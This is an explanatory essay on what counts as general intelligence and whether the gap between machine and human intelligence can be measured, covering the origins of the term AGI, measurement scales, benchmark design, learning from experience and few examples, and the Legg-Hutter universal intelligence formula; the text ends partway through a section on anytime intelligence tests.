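# What counts as general intelligence, and whether the gap between machine and human intelligence can be measured

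## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, meaning mental rather than physical ones. Researchers disagree about how far off such a machine is, and a few think it already exists. They disagree partly because they interpret the evidence differently, but also because they mean different things by "general intelligence" and measure the distance to it in different ways.

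Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show why the distance between machine and human intelligence is hard to state. In 2026 the best of them solve problems in research mathematics that nearly everyone would fail, yet the same model may retain nothing of what its user explained to it last week. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, explains that many current systems learn only while their developers train them, or "in context", from the text of the conversation they are in. What they learn in context is lost when the conversation ends. Many people are bad at mathematics but remember last week well. Nobody can say whether the model or such a person is more intelligent, or by how much, without first deciding how to weigh mathematics against memory.

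### Narrow and general, skill and ability

A narrow AI performs well only on the kind of task its makers built or trained it for. The usual example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go player in 2016. As the roboticist Alan Winfield pointed out in Robohub's *What is artificial intelligence?* (2018), AlphaGo can only play Go. An AGI would have to play a decent game of Go and also draft a contract, learn a new card game from its rules and notice when a friend is upset.

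*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates two quantities that that contrast mixes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The paper's table of systems, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), places AlphaGo and the chess computer Deep Blue at or above the 99th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, but classes both as narrow. It classes ChatGPT, as of September 2023, as general but at the lowest level for AI, "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human".

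Skill means how well a system does one task, such as translating a French contract. An ability is an underlying trait that affects many tasks. A person with a good memory, for example, will pick up vocabulary faster and also find the way back to the hotel. Testers can score a skill directly, but they have to infer an ability from several tasks, and the inference can be wrong. If a reasoning test's questions were in a system's training data, its high score may come from recall. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what its designers meant it to measure. Burnell and colleagues list construct validity among the main sources of uncertainty in any estimate of a machine's abilities, along with poorly made tasks and randomness. Randomness matters because a model that attempts the same task twice can produce very different results.

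Most of the figures in circulation come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score is the percentage that a system gets right. Such a score means little without a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which charts the best AI score beside the human one on several benchmarks, gives people 92 per cent on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. For office work and household chores, the human scores in the chart are assumed to be 100 per cent, not measured, because the designers chose tasks people routinely do. Office workers misfile things and miss deadlines, so their true score is probably lower and the gap smaller.

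Current systems have a jagged profile across many benchmarks, scoring far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes similar unevenness at a smaller scale, with "pockets" of high competence beside "holes" of high error, and notes that a small change in phrasing or format can flip a system's performance. People's abilities are uneven too, but other people can usually guess where the gaps are. They can assume, for example, that someone who can explain quantum chemistry can also count the chairs in a room. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that such guesses fail for machines because machines lack some of the abilities that produce human performance. If so, a machine's high score on one task is weaker evidence of how it will do on another than a person's score would be.

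### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. It warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an arms race. Gubrud used the phrase for AI that could run a war economy without people, and he set three conditions for it: the system rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, it can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and it is usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The system did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as it could replace human brains in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle. Gubrud also doubted that machines would pass through a stage of human equivalence.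 He expected them to develop through "varied and unexpected forms" instead, which was a fairly good forecast of the jagged profile.

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the phrase again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, according to Burnell and colleagues, one of whom is Legg. Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers the year as "2002 or so". Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level capabilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He and Pennachin also had doubts about "strong AI", because its opposite, "weak AI", doesn't suit a program that plays chess as well as Deep Blue, and because the philosopher John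 Searle had already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel asked friends for suggestions and liked Legg's best. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, gave the name to the whole field.

Their book describes a different AGI from Gubrud's. Gubrud's does the jobs that people do. The book's, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, has some self-understanding and self-control, solves complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learns to solve problems it didn't know about when it was created. A system trained in advance on every job in the economy could in principle meet Gubrud's definition and fail the book's. Burnell and colleagues also quote Gubrud's older definition without the words "industrial or military", which widens it from two kinds of work to operations of any kind. Goertzel himself finds "general" a problematic word,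 because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

### What kind of number a gap can be

Anyone who speaks of a distance between two minds assumes that numbers for minds behave like numbers for lengths, which they may not. The psychologist S. S. Stevens took up the general problem after a committee of British scientists debated for seven years whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness, and failed to agree. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), he proposed that measurement is the assignment of numerals by a rule, and that the rule determines how the numerals may be used. Apart from numerals that serve only as labels, like those on football shirts, he described three kinds of scale.

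Positions in a race form an ordinal scale. They show the order in which the runners finished, but not whether the winner was ahead by one second or ten minutes. If scores for machines and people are ordinal, they can show that a machine ranks above a certain person, or above 90 per cent of a group, but not by how much.

Celsius temperature is an interval scale. Differences are meaningful because the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but ratios are not, because the zero is set by convention. A day at 20°C is not twice as warm as a day at 10°C, and in Fahrenheit the same two days are at 68 and 50. An interval scale can still show that a gap has halved. Suppose people are at 30 on the Celsius scale and a machine rises from 10 to 20. The gap shrinks from 20 degrees to 10. In Fahrenheit, people are at 86 and the machine rises from 50 to 68, so the gap shrinks from 36 degrees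 to 18, which is also half.

Length also has a true zero, so it is measured on a ratio scale. A two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank, whether we measure in inches or metres. We would need a ratio scale of intelligence to claim that a machine is half as intelligent as a person.

Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, though he thought that they "try to approximate interval scales". He saw no problem in the lack of a zero point, because the traits that psychologists measure are usually present in everyone to a degree that is large compared with the differences between people, so nobody needs to define zero intelligence. That reasoning holds for comparisons among people, but it is harder to extend to machines, some of which entirely lack an ability that all healthy adults have, such as memory from one conversation to the next.

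A percentage score has a zero, and 80 correct answers are twice as many as 40, but this doesn't mean that one test-taker has twice the ability of another. If a test has many easy questions and a few very hard ones, going from 40 to 80 may take a smaller increase in ability than going from 80 to 90. A test with a different mix of questions would also give a different ratio for the same two test-takers. Researchers routinely average and subtract such scores. Stevens tolerated this because it often leads to useful results, but warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Wright, in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, is stricter. He objects that Stevens seemed to let the investigator decide what kind of scale a test yields, and he favours the methods of the statistician Georg Rasch, which try to construct an interval scale from the raw observations.

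### Five choices behind any figure

Anyone who measures the gap between machine and human intelligence has to choose five things: the tasks, the people to compare machines with, the rule for combining scores, the unit, and the tools each side may use. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, gives AGI scores of 27 per cent to GPT-4 and 57 per cent to GPT-5. Those scores depend on all five choices, and changing any of them could change the result.

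The tasks come first because choosing different ones can change the answer even if the machines stay the same. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues object that some tasks that call for intelligence, such as those that draw on emotional understanding, may have no clear price. They require only non-physical tasks, while the psychologist Gary Marcus has proposed tests that include cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. Robots are still far behind people at household work in the chart in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, so including the kitchen test widens the measured gap.

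Two frameworks from the same company, with three authors in common, differ on which people a machine should be compared with. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would count only people who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A program that plays chess as well as an average club player would rank near the middle of the first group but near the top of the second, because most people in the second group hardly play.

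Someone then has to combine many scores into one verdict. For example, on three tests marked out of 100, a machine might score 95 in mathematics, 90 in translation and 10 in remembering last week's conversation, while a person scores 60 on all three.

| Rule for combining | Machine | Person | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 65 | 60 | Machine ahead by 5 |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the three scores multiplied together) | 44 | 60 | Person ahead by 16 |
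| Lowest score | 10 | 60 | Person ahead by 50 |
| Tests won | 2 | 1 | Machine ahead |

Averaging a system's scores lets great skill in mathematics make up for a missing memory, while taking the lowest score does not. An average also requires scales with equal steps, and a geometric mean requires a true zero as well. Among published proposals, Morris and colleagues award a level to a system that reaches it on most tasks. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) takes the worst result within each family of abilities, such as reasoning or memory, and then sets a minimum for every family. Burnell and colleagues report a system's standing on each of ten faculties rather than a single number. Their caution is justified because, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) observes, two systems with similar overall scores can be good at mostly different things.

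The gap between machine and human intelligence may be measured in percentages of questions, percentiles of people, points on a statistical scale or hours of skilled human work. Percentiles are ordinal, so a rise from the 50th to the 60th may not be the same gain in ability as a rise from the 89th to the 99th. Once a machine beats everyone in the sample, a percentile also cannot show by how much. Hours have a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one task takes twice as long as another, but a machine that can do the longer task is not necessarily twice as able.

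Tools are probably the most awkward of the five. A language model usually works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, since developers often do not disclose its inner workings and the parts may not be separable. They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools also change what some tests measure. With internet access, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching. They conclude that the people in the baseline should at least have the same tools as the machine. Published comparisons do not always give people the tools they would use at work. For example, the human figure for medical diagnosis in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* comes from generalist physicians working without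 search.

If developers give the model that forgets last week's conversation a harness that saves notes and loads them into the next session, it may answer questions about that conversation correctly, much as a forgetful person with a diary would. A tester who counts the notes as part of the system will record a functioning memory, while one who tests the model alone will record none.

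## How human problem-solving differs from narrow machine performance

Most people remember what happened at work and also do the next job a little better because of it. A diary lets a forgetful person answer questions about last week, but it does little to improve their work. Critics of AI have thought that people can learn on the job and machines can't. They have also pointed to applying old knowledge to unfamiliar problems, learning from few examples, judging what is relevant, and seeing and moving in the physical world. Most of these criticisms are older than ChatGPT, and some remain more convincing than others.

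### Transfer to unfamiliar problems

A person who learns a game forms a model of what the objects are, what causes what, and what the player is trying to do. If the goal changes, most of the model is still useful. A narrow program may store only which action tends to work in each situation, which doesn't help once a different action is needed. A tester can tell the two kinds of learner apart by letting each master a task and then changing the task.

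*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), by Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman, contains the best-known comparison of this kind, based on the 1983 Atari game Frostbite. The player builds an igloo piece by piece by jumping between moving ice floes, while avoiding bears and snow geese, and must reach the igloo before time runs out. The machine was DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network that learned by trial and error which joystick moves raised the score. DQN reached human level or better on 29 of 49 Atari games, though its developers trained it separately for each one.

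Frostbite was not among the 29 games. The professional player in the comparison had about two hours of practice. DQN had 924 hours, or about 38 days of continuous play, and its training replayed each frame about eight more times on average. It still scored less than 10 per cent of the professional's total. Improved versions later reached 83 and 96 per cent, but they also needed a lot of play. After two hours, the version that eventually reached 83 per cent was below 3.5 per cent, compared with about 1.5 per cent for random play. It reached 19 per cent after 116 hours and 46 per cent after 231.

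Ullman and Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the paper, then tried the game after each watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Ullman scored 7,810 points after 15 minutes of practice and Tenenbaum scored 6,710 after no more than 20, compared with the professional's average of 4,335. This was an informal test on two people who knew what they hoped to find, but the difference is so large that a more careful experiment would probably not reverse it.

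The ratio of almost 500 to 1 between DQN's hours and the professional's is harder to interpret, because it covers everything DQN ever experienced but only the time the professional spent on this one game. People come to Frostbite knowing what ice and bears are, and that falling into freezing water is bad. Lake and colleagues suspected that such knowledge explains much of the human advantage. They also proposed new goals for the same game, such as getting the lowest possible score, collecting as many fish as possible, or beating a friend by only a little. They argued that DQN would fail badly at these without retraining, whereas a person can start on any of them after hearing one sentence.

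A language model can also take a new goal from one sentence, and this is where the gap has shrunk most since 2016. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gave AI systems 600 assignments from 89 professional roles, in fields including finance, law, healthcare and engineering. The testers did not modify the models between roles, whereas DQN needed a separately trained network for every Atari game. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 47.67 per cent of the assignments.

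However, breadth is not quite the same as transfer. Training text covers most professions, so a model that drafts a good contract may be drawing on thousands of contracts rather than applying what it knows to something new. The ARC puzzles are an attempt to separate the two by making prior knowledge as useless as possible.

### Learning from few examples

People can recognise an unfamiliar handwritten character after seeing it once. They can also draw new versions of it, split it into strokes and invent similar characters. The standard test of digit recognition gives a machine 6,000 images of each digit to learn from, and by 2012 the best networks had an error rate of 0.2 per cent, close to a person's. Lake and colleagues argued that people had still learned more from fewer examples, because they learn a concept of how the character is put together. Counting the examples each learner needs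 to reach a given level shows this difference.

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Frank (2023) estimated that a child in a talkative home hears up to a million words a month, and a child who hears little language about 100,000. An adult of 20 who reads two or three books a week could reach 400 million words in total. OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from 500 billion tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and DeepMind's Chinchilla from a trillion. The last column below divides Chinchilla's trillion by each human figure, which slightly overstates the ratios because a text contains more tokens than words.

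| Person | Words heard or read | Chinchilla's data as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child of 5 who hears little language | 6 million | about 170,000 |
| Child of 5 in a talkative home | 60 million | about 17,000 |
| Adult of 20 with little language and no reading | 30 million | about 33,000 |
| Adult of 20 who reads a lot | 400 million | 2,500 |

The data gap between children and AI models has widened as the models have grown. Frank (2025), in *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, put it at a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold at least, and in some cases a millionfold. According to *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, a person would need 92,000 years to learn language at ChatGPT's rate. At Frank's upper rate of a million words a month, 92,000 years amounts to about 1.1 trillion words.

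Frank offers three explanations, which may all be true. Evolution may have equipped infants with some grasp of objects and other people before they hear a word. Children also see, touch and taste what words refer to. And adults talk with them, usually in simple sentences about something nearby, while a model gets text from strangers and can't ask questions. The first two explanations make the ratio harder to interpret, because if hundreds of millions of years of evolution count as training, or a child's visual experience counts as data, the child has had far more than 60 million words' worth. Frank also warns that researchers test models on complex reasoning but give children simple tasks and a lot of help. This difference in testing can't be the whole explanation, because adults also pass most of the models' tests after encountering a tiny fraction of the text.

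In the BabyLM challenge, which has run since 2023, entrants train language models on no more than 10 million or 100 million words to see how much they learn. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the results. The main test consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the higher probability to the correct sentence. The best entry got 81 per cent right after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people got about 90 per cent right on the same test, and their pooled answers were 96 per cent right.

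Learning this kind of grammar evidently doesn't require a trillion words, but the near-tie makes the models look better than they are. Some entrants passed the same text through their models up to ten times, so a model with a budget of 100 million words may have processed a billion. Children hear a sentence once, and they reach adult-like syntax at about five, after some 50 million words. Models limited to human amounts of text also hardly beat chance at forming questions. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* points out that children can ask and understand basic questions by the age of two. The BabyLM models also haven't mastered the open-ended writing that made large models famous.

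Once trained, however, a model may learn a new task from a few examples. Shown three examples of an invented code, it may decipher a fourth. Frank notes that this ability seems to appear only at very large scales of training data. A fair comparison would therefore match a model's training with a person's upbringing, and the examples in its prompt with Ullman's 15 minutes of practice at Frostbite. Machines still need far more data in training than people do growing up, but the gap in learning a new task afterwards is much smaller than it was in 2016. However, the model doesn't retain what it learned from the prompt after the conversation ends.

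### Learning without forgetting

A neural network stores everything it learns in one shared set of weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Researchers found in 1989 that training a network on a second task could overwrite what it had learned from the first, a problem now known as catastrophic forgetting. People also forget, but learning a new language rarely makes them lose an unrelated skill such as cooking. Partly to avoid such damage, developers usually freeze a language model's weights before releasing it. Anything the model learns later has to be stored in its context or in notes saved by the software around it.

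A good test of learning on the job is a long series of related tasks in one place, such as a particular company's database. The learner should do better on the later ones than a newcomer would. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built six such series and ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh every time. They calculated the benefit of experience as

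gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 per cent. Dividing by the room left for improvement lets the testers compare strong systems with weak ones. A clever system that learns nothing from experience has a gain of zero.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average gain over the six series, 25.4 per cent, when the whole history of its work was left in its context. Its gain fell to 18.2 per cent when it kept a notepad instead. A more elaborate system, which gave GPT-5.4 a "playbook" that it updated after each task, gained only 8.6 per cent and cost the most to run.

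In one series, the system answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. Halfway through, the database's owners rename the tables and reformat columns. Systems often kept relying on early, incorrect assumptions about the data even after feedback that their answers were wrong. The 25 per cent figure is a share of the room the system had left for improvement. It doesn't compare the system's gain with what a person would gain from the same experience, so it isn't a direct measure of the gap between machines and people. Asawa and colleagues also tested only systems with frozen weights, so methods that update the weights might do better.

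*Continual Learning Exam* tested newer models on longer work. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five assignments in one job, and a system has to pass each assignment to reach the next. Opus 5 passed all five in 23.3 per cent of the tasks. Across all 17 combinations of model and harness, feedback and a second attempt raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. These figures are weaker evidence about learning than the gains in Asawa and colleagues' study because they mix learning with general competence. A system that fails the first assignment never gets the chance to show that it could have learned from it.

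An agent's performance also depends on whether it learns from instruction or from its own experience. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested an agent built on the model Mistral Large, again with frozen weights. The agent succeeded in 6.4 per cent of attempts without a memory, 10.3 per cent when it learned from its own experience and about 17 per cent when it received instruction. But it retained only 65 per cent of the solutions it gained through instruction, compared with 88 per cent of those it gained from experience.

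A few researchers are trying to change models' weights after release. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edited some of its own weights, rather than just saving notes, and raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. But each session started again from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate, and the newspaper found no independent replication. The evidence that people and machines still differ is clearest for durable learning after release.

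### Common sense and relevance

In the 1960s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began attacking the work of AI researchers such as Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. He thought AI had a more fundamental problem than a shortage of data. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart recount that by 1955, Newell and Simon had concluded that strings of bits could represent features of the real world, and that rules in a program could represent relationships between them.

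Dreyfus argued that any real situation contains endless facts, hardly any of which matter. A program would need a rule to pick out the relevant ones, then another rule to decide when the first applies, and so on. He thought people escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and habits, and are already involved in the situation rather than starting from a list of facts. Someone running out of a burning house, for example, doesn't have to consider the colour of the curtains before ignoring it.

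Dreyfus also denied that early successes showed much. He used the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's phrase "first step fallacy" for the assumption that a successful first step puts researchers on the way to the last one. He compared this first step to climbing a hill, which gives no assurance of reaching the sky. A review of his book in The New York Review of Books noted his many examples of small successes leading to overconfidence.

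Many people commit this fallacy when a benchmark score goes up, but pointing it out shows only that progress so far does not guarantee success. Showing that an obstacle prevents further progress requires a separate argument, and Dreyfus's argument about relevance applies best to programs that follow hand-written rules. A language model is not given rules of relevance but learns from text what people tend to mention and what they leave out. When asked how to get a sofa up a narrow staircase, a good model will bring up the turn at the landing and ignore the upholstery. Dreyfus was largely right about the research programme he attacked, but his argument does not show that every other method will fail.

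A test of whether a system can judge relevance has to mix the facts that matter with others that look as if they might. One of Asawa and colleagues' series comes close. It gives systems data from epidemiological studies that contain many misleading correlations but share a structure that experts confirmed a learner could find. No system found it. The result shows that machines judge what matters much less reliably in an unfamiliar setting than in one that people have written about at length. It doesn't show that they lack common sense, because this kind of inference is hard for people too.

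### Perception and movement

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing, grasping and balancing feel easy because evolution has refined them in animals over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because people aren't very good at it. The obvious test of these older skills in a robot is whether it can make a cup of tea in a kitchen it has never seen.

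According to Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Dreyfus argued that nobody should expect a computer-controlled robot arm to be quick enough to play ping-pong. Papert was hostile to Dreyfus, so his account may be unfair, but robots have since beaten amateur players at table tennis. A table tennis robot is a narrow machine, though, and its success is little evidence that robots can do housework. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* compares benchmarks and finds that robots are still far behind people at household work. Part of the problem, according to NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026), is that a robot can practise for millions of steps in one place and still meet something new when the lighting changes or an object is lighter than expected. Researchers at NYU have developed a way for a robot's internal model of the world to adjust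 to such surprises while it plans.

Perception has improved faster than movement. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that on a set of spatial reasoning tasks OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 43.8 per cent and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 70.8 per cent. People average 88.9 per cent. On IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance. On a visual IQ test, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the puzzles as text rather than as pictures, which suggests that they reasoned well but had trouble perceiving the pictures. All of these scores are from 2025 or earlier, and if models have kept improving as fast as they did on the spatial reasoning tasks, some of the gaps may already have closed.

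Tenenbaum still finds the pattern strange. MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI* describes a talk in which he showed the audience a CAPTCHA, one of the distorted words that websites use to tell people from programs. People read it at once as "uncertainty", but an AI system answered "CAPTCHA" and rated its answer as highly certain. He said such systems can outdo biologists at protein folding without knowing what a protein is. One error by one system is weak evidence, though few people who can read would make the same error.

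### A difference in degree or in kind

If people and machines differ in degree, they lie on the same scale, and the gap between them can be measured in hours of practice, words of text or percentage points. If they differ in kind, they may reach the same score by different means, and the score will not show the difference.

Khoja and Hiscott take the first view. They expect ordinary research to fix vision and one breakthrough, about as big as the first reasoning models, to fix long-term learning. Mark Girolami, a Cambridge professor, says something similar in Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026). He thinks the systems fail to learn from experience mainly because of how people design and deploy them, not necessarily because of a limit in the architecture. He has a commercial reason to hold this view, since he co-founded a company that is developing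 a remedy.

Lawrence (2019), in *Narrowing the Intelligence Gap*, is closer to the second view. He argues that engineers design a machine to do one thing with as few parts as possible, whereas evolution eliminates whatever fails, so living things have a lot of redundancy and cope with surprises. He thought engineers could address this difference by changing how they design systems, but that another difference between artificial and natural intelligence was more fundamental and might never go away.

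The BabyLM results offer some evidence that children and language models differ in kind in how they learn language. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same grammar score as models trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. If models learned as children do, the conversation should have helped them more. Other comparisons gave mixed results. Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and language models appear to be "computationally distinct". Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who organised the challenge, found that models could learn robust generalisations from 100 million words, though not yet by mechanisms that are plausible for people. Linguists dispute how much children depend on speech addressed to them, which complicates the comparison. In some communities, children hear very little of it and still learn to talk.

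A difference in kind can still show up in a score if it affects behaviour, but someone has to think of the right test. The version of DQN that reached 96 per cent of the professional's score on Frostbite looks almost human by that measure, but a test that asked it to lose on purpose would reveal a difference.

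## Intelligence as success across all possible environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence by a score that counts every possible test, so nobody has to think of the right one. Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would suit a fly, a person and a chess program. They condensed some 70 informal definitions into one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned it into a formula.

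### How the formula works

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is anything that acts, such as a program or a person pressing keys, and an environment is anything that responds, such as a game or a maze. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent chooses an action. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the agent has to work them out from the rewards, much as a dog learns a trick from treats.

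One of their examples is a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down on the next turn and gets 16 times the reward for resting on that turn. An agent that looks only one turn ahead stays at the bottom, except for occasional random moves, while one that looks two turns ahead climbs and collects more reward.

The formula adds up such results over all environments:

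Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is an environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Chance is allowed, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on which computer runs the program, so someone has to choose a "reference machine".
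- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. It halves with every extra bit.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, the expected answer to an intelligence test question about what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits these four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but nobody would call that the intelligent answer. When simple environments have more weight, an agent that prefers simple explanations will do better on average.

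*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That appeal is suspect because Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between explanations, and it doesn't follow that simple tasks should count for more in a score. The formula gives simple tasks enormously more weight. If it takes 100 more bits to describe running a small shop than to describe noughts and crosses, the shop has less than a million-million-millionth of the weight, so success at paid work would hardly affect the total.

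The formula distinguishes narrow systems from general ones. Deep Blue gets a very high V in chess and a low one almost everywhere else, and chess has a small weight. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a simple learner that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation. The learner would lose every game to Deep Blue, but it can exploit basic regularities in a huge number of environments, so its universal intelligence is higher.

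They were less sure about people and wondered whether a person might score no higher than some learning algorithms. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling signals from the senses, which are of little use in an abstract game of symbols and rewards.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top of the scale. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate any agent's exact Υ.

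### Why the reference machine matters

Suppose only three environments exist: a guessing game, a maze and an auction. On one reference machine, their shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. A specialist gets the full reward in the guessing game and nothing in the other two. A generalist gets half the reward in each. On a second reference machine, the guessing game takes 3 bits and the auction takes 1.

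| Environment | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing game | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Auction | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Υ on machine 1** | | | **0.5** | **0.4375** |
| **Υ on machine 2** | | | **0.125** | **0.4375** |

On the first machine, the specialist scores slightly higher than the generalist, which is odd for a measure of general intelligence. On the second, it scores less than a third as high as the generalist, although neither agent has changed. The ratio between two agents' scores therefore holds only for one reference machine, even though Υ looks like a ratio scale in Stevens's sense, with a zero and a fixed unit of reward.

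Real programming languages differ in the same way. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that a machine resembling Lisp would give more weight to environments with compact list descriptions, while one resembling Prolog would favour environments with logical rules.

The choice of reference machine can change how agents rank, even though a theorem limits its effect on Kolmogorov complexity. Switching machines changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program on one machine can simulate the other. A difference of ten bits hardly matters for a file of a million bits, but complexity is an exponent in Legg and Hutter's formula, so ten bits change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. In the toy case, two bits were enough to reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen, but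 they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that the machines were simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. AIXI, using its own reference machine, takes a particular first action. In one possible environment, this action brings a reward of 0 for ever and any other first action brings the maximum for ever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. Measured on that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

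For any policy that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, one can also choose a reference machine that puts it as close as you like to the top of the scale. Leike and Hutter also describe a version of AIXI whose own reference machine makes the agent almost certain that leaving a set routine leads to zero reward for ever. It sticks to the routine as long as the routine yields even a little reward, so it never finds out that it was wrong. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence, a measure Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

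Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural. Allowing only natural machines would exclude them, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One attempt tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but no stable ranking exists. Another idea is to require short translation programs between the chosen machine and a standard one, but someone still has to choose the standard, and a short translation wouldn't guarantee a sensible machine. In one of Leike and Hutter's constructions, the machine that keeps AIXI in its routine by making it expect bad outcomes otherwise needs only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

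The result describes a worst case, and a reasonable choice of reference machine may still rank similar agents reliably. Comparing people with machines is harder because they do well in such different environments. A fairly small shift of weight from environments of objects and faces to environments of symbols could change which scores higher.

### Turning the definition into a test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, set out to design an "anytime" test for any biological or artificial system, present or future. According to the anYnt project's page, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, such a test should give a rough estimate of the subject's level quickly and become more accurate the longer it runs. A tester could stop early if an ape lost interest, or test a program for days. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence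 Test Λone*, complained that existing tests of people and animals either lack a mathematical basis or don't suit every kind of subject, and that most have both faults.

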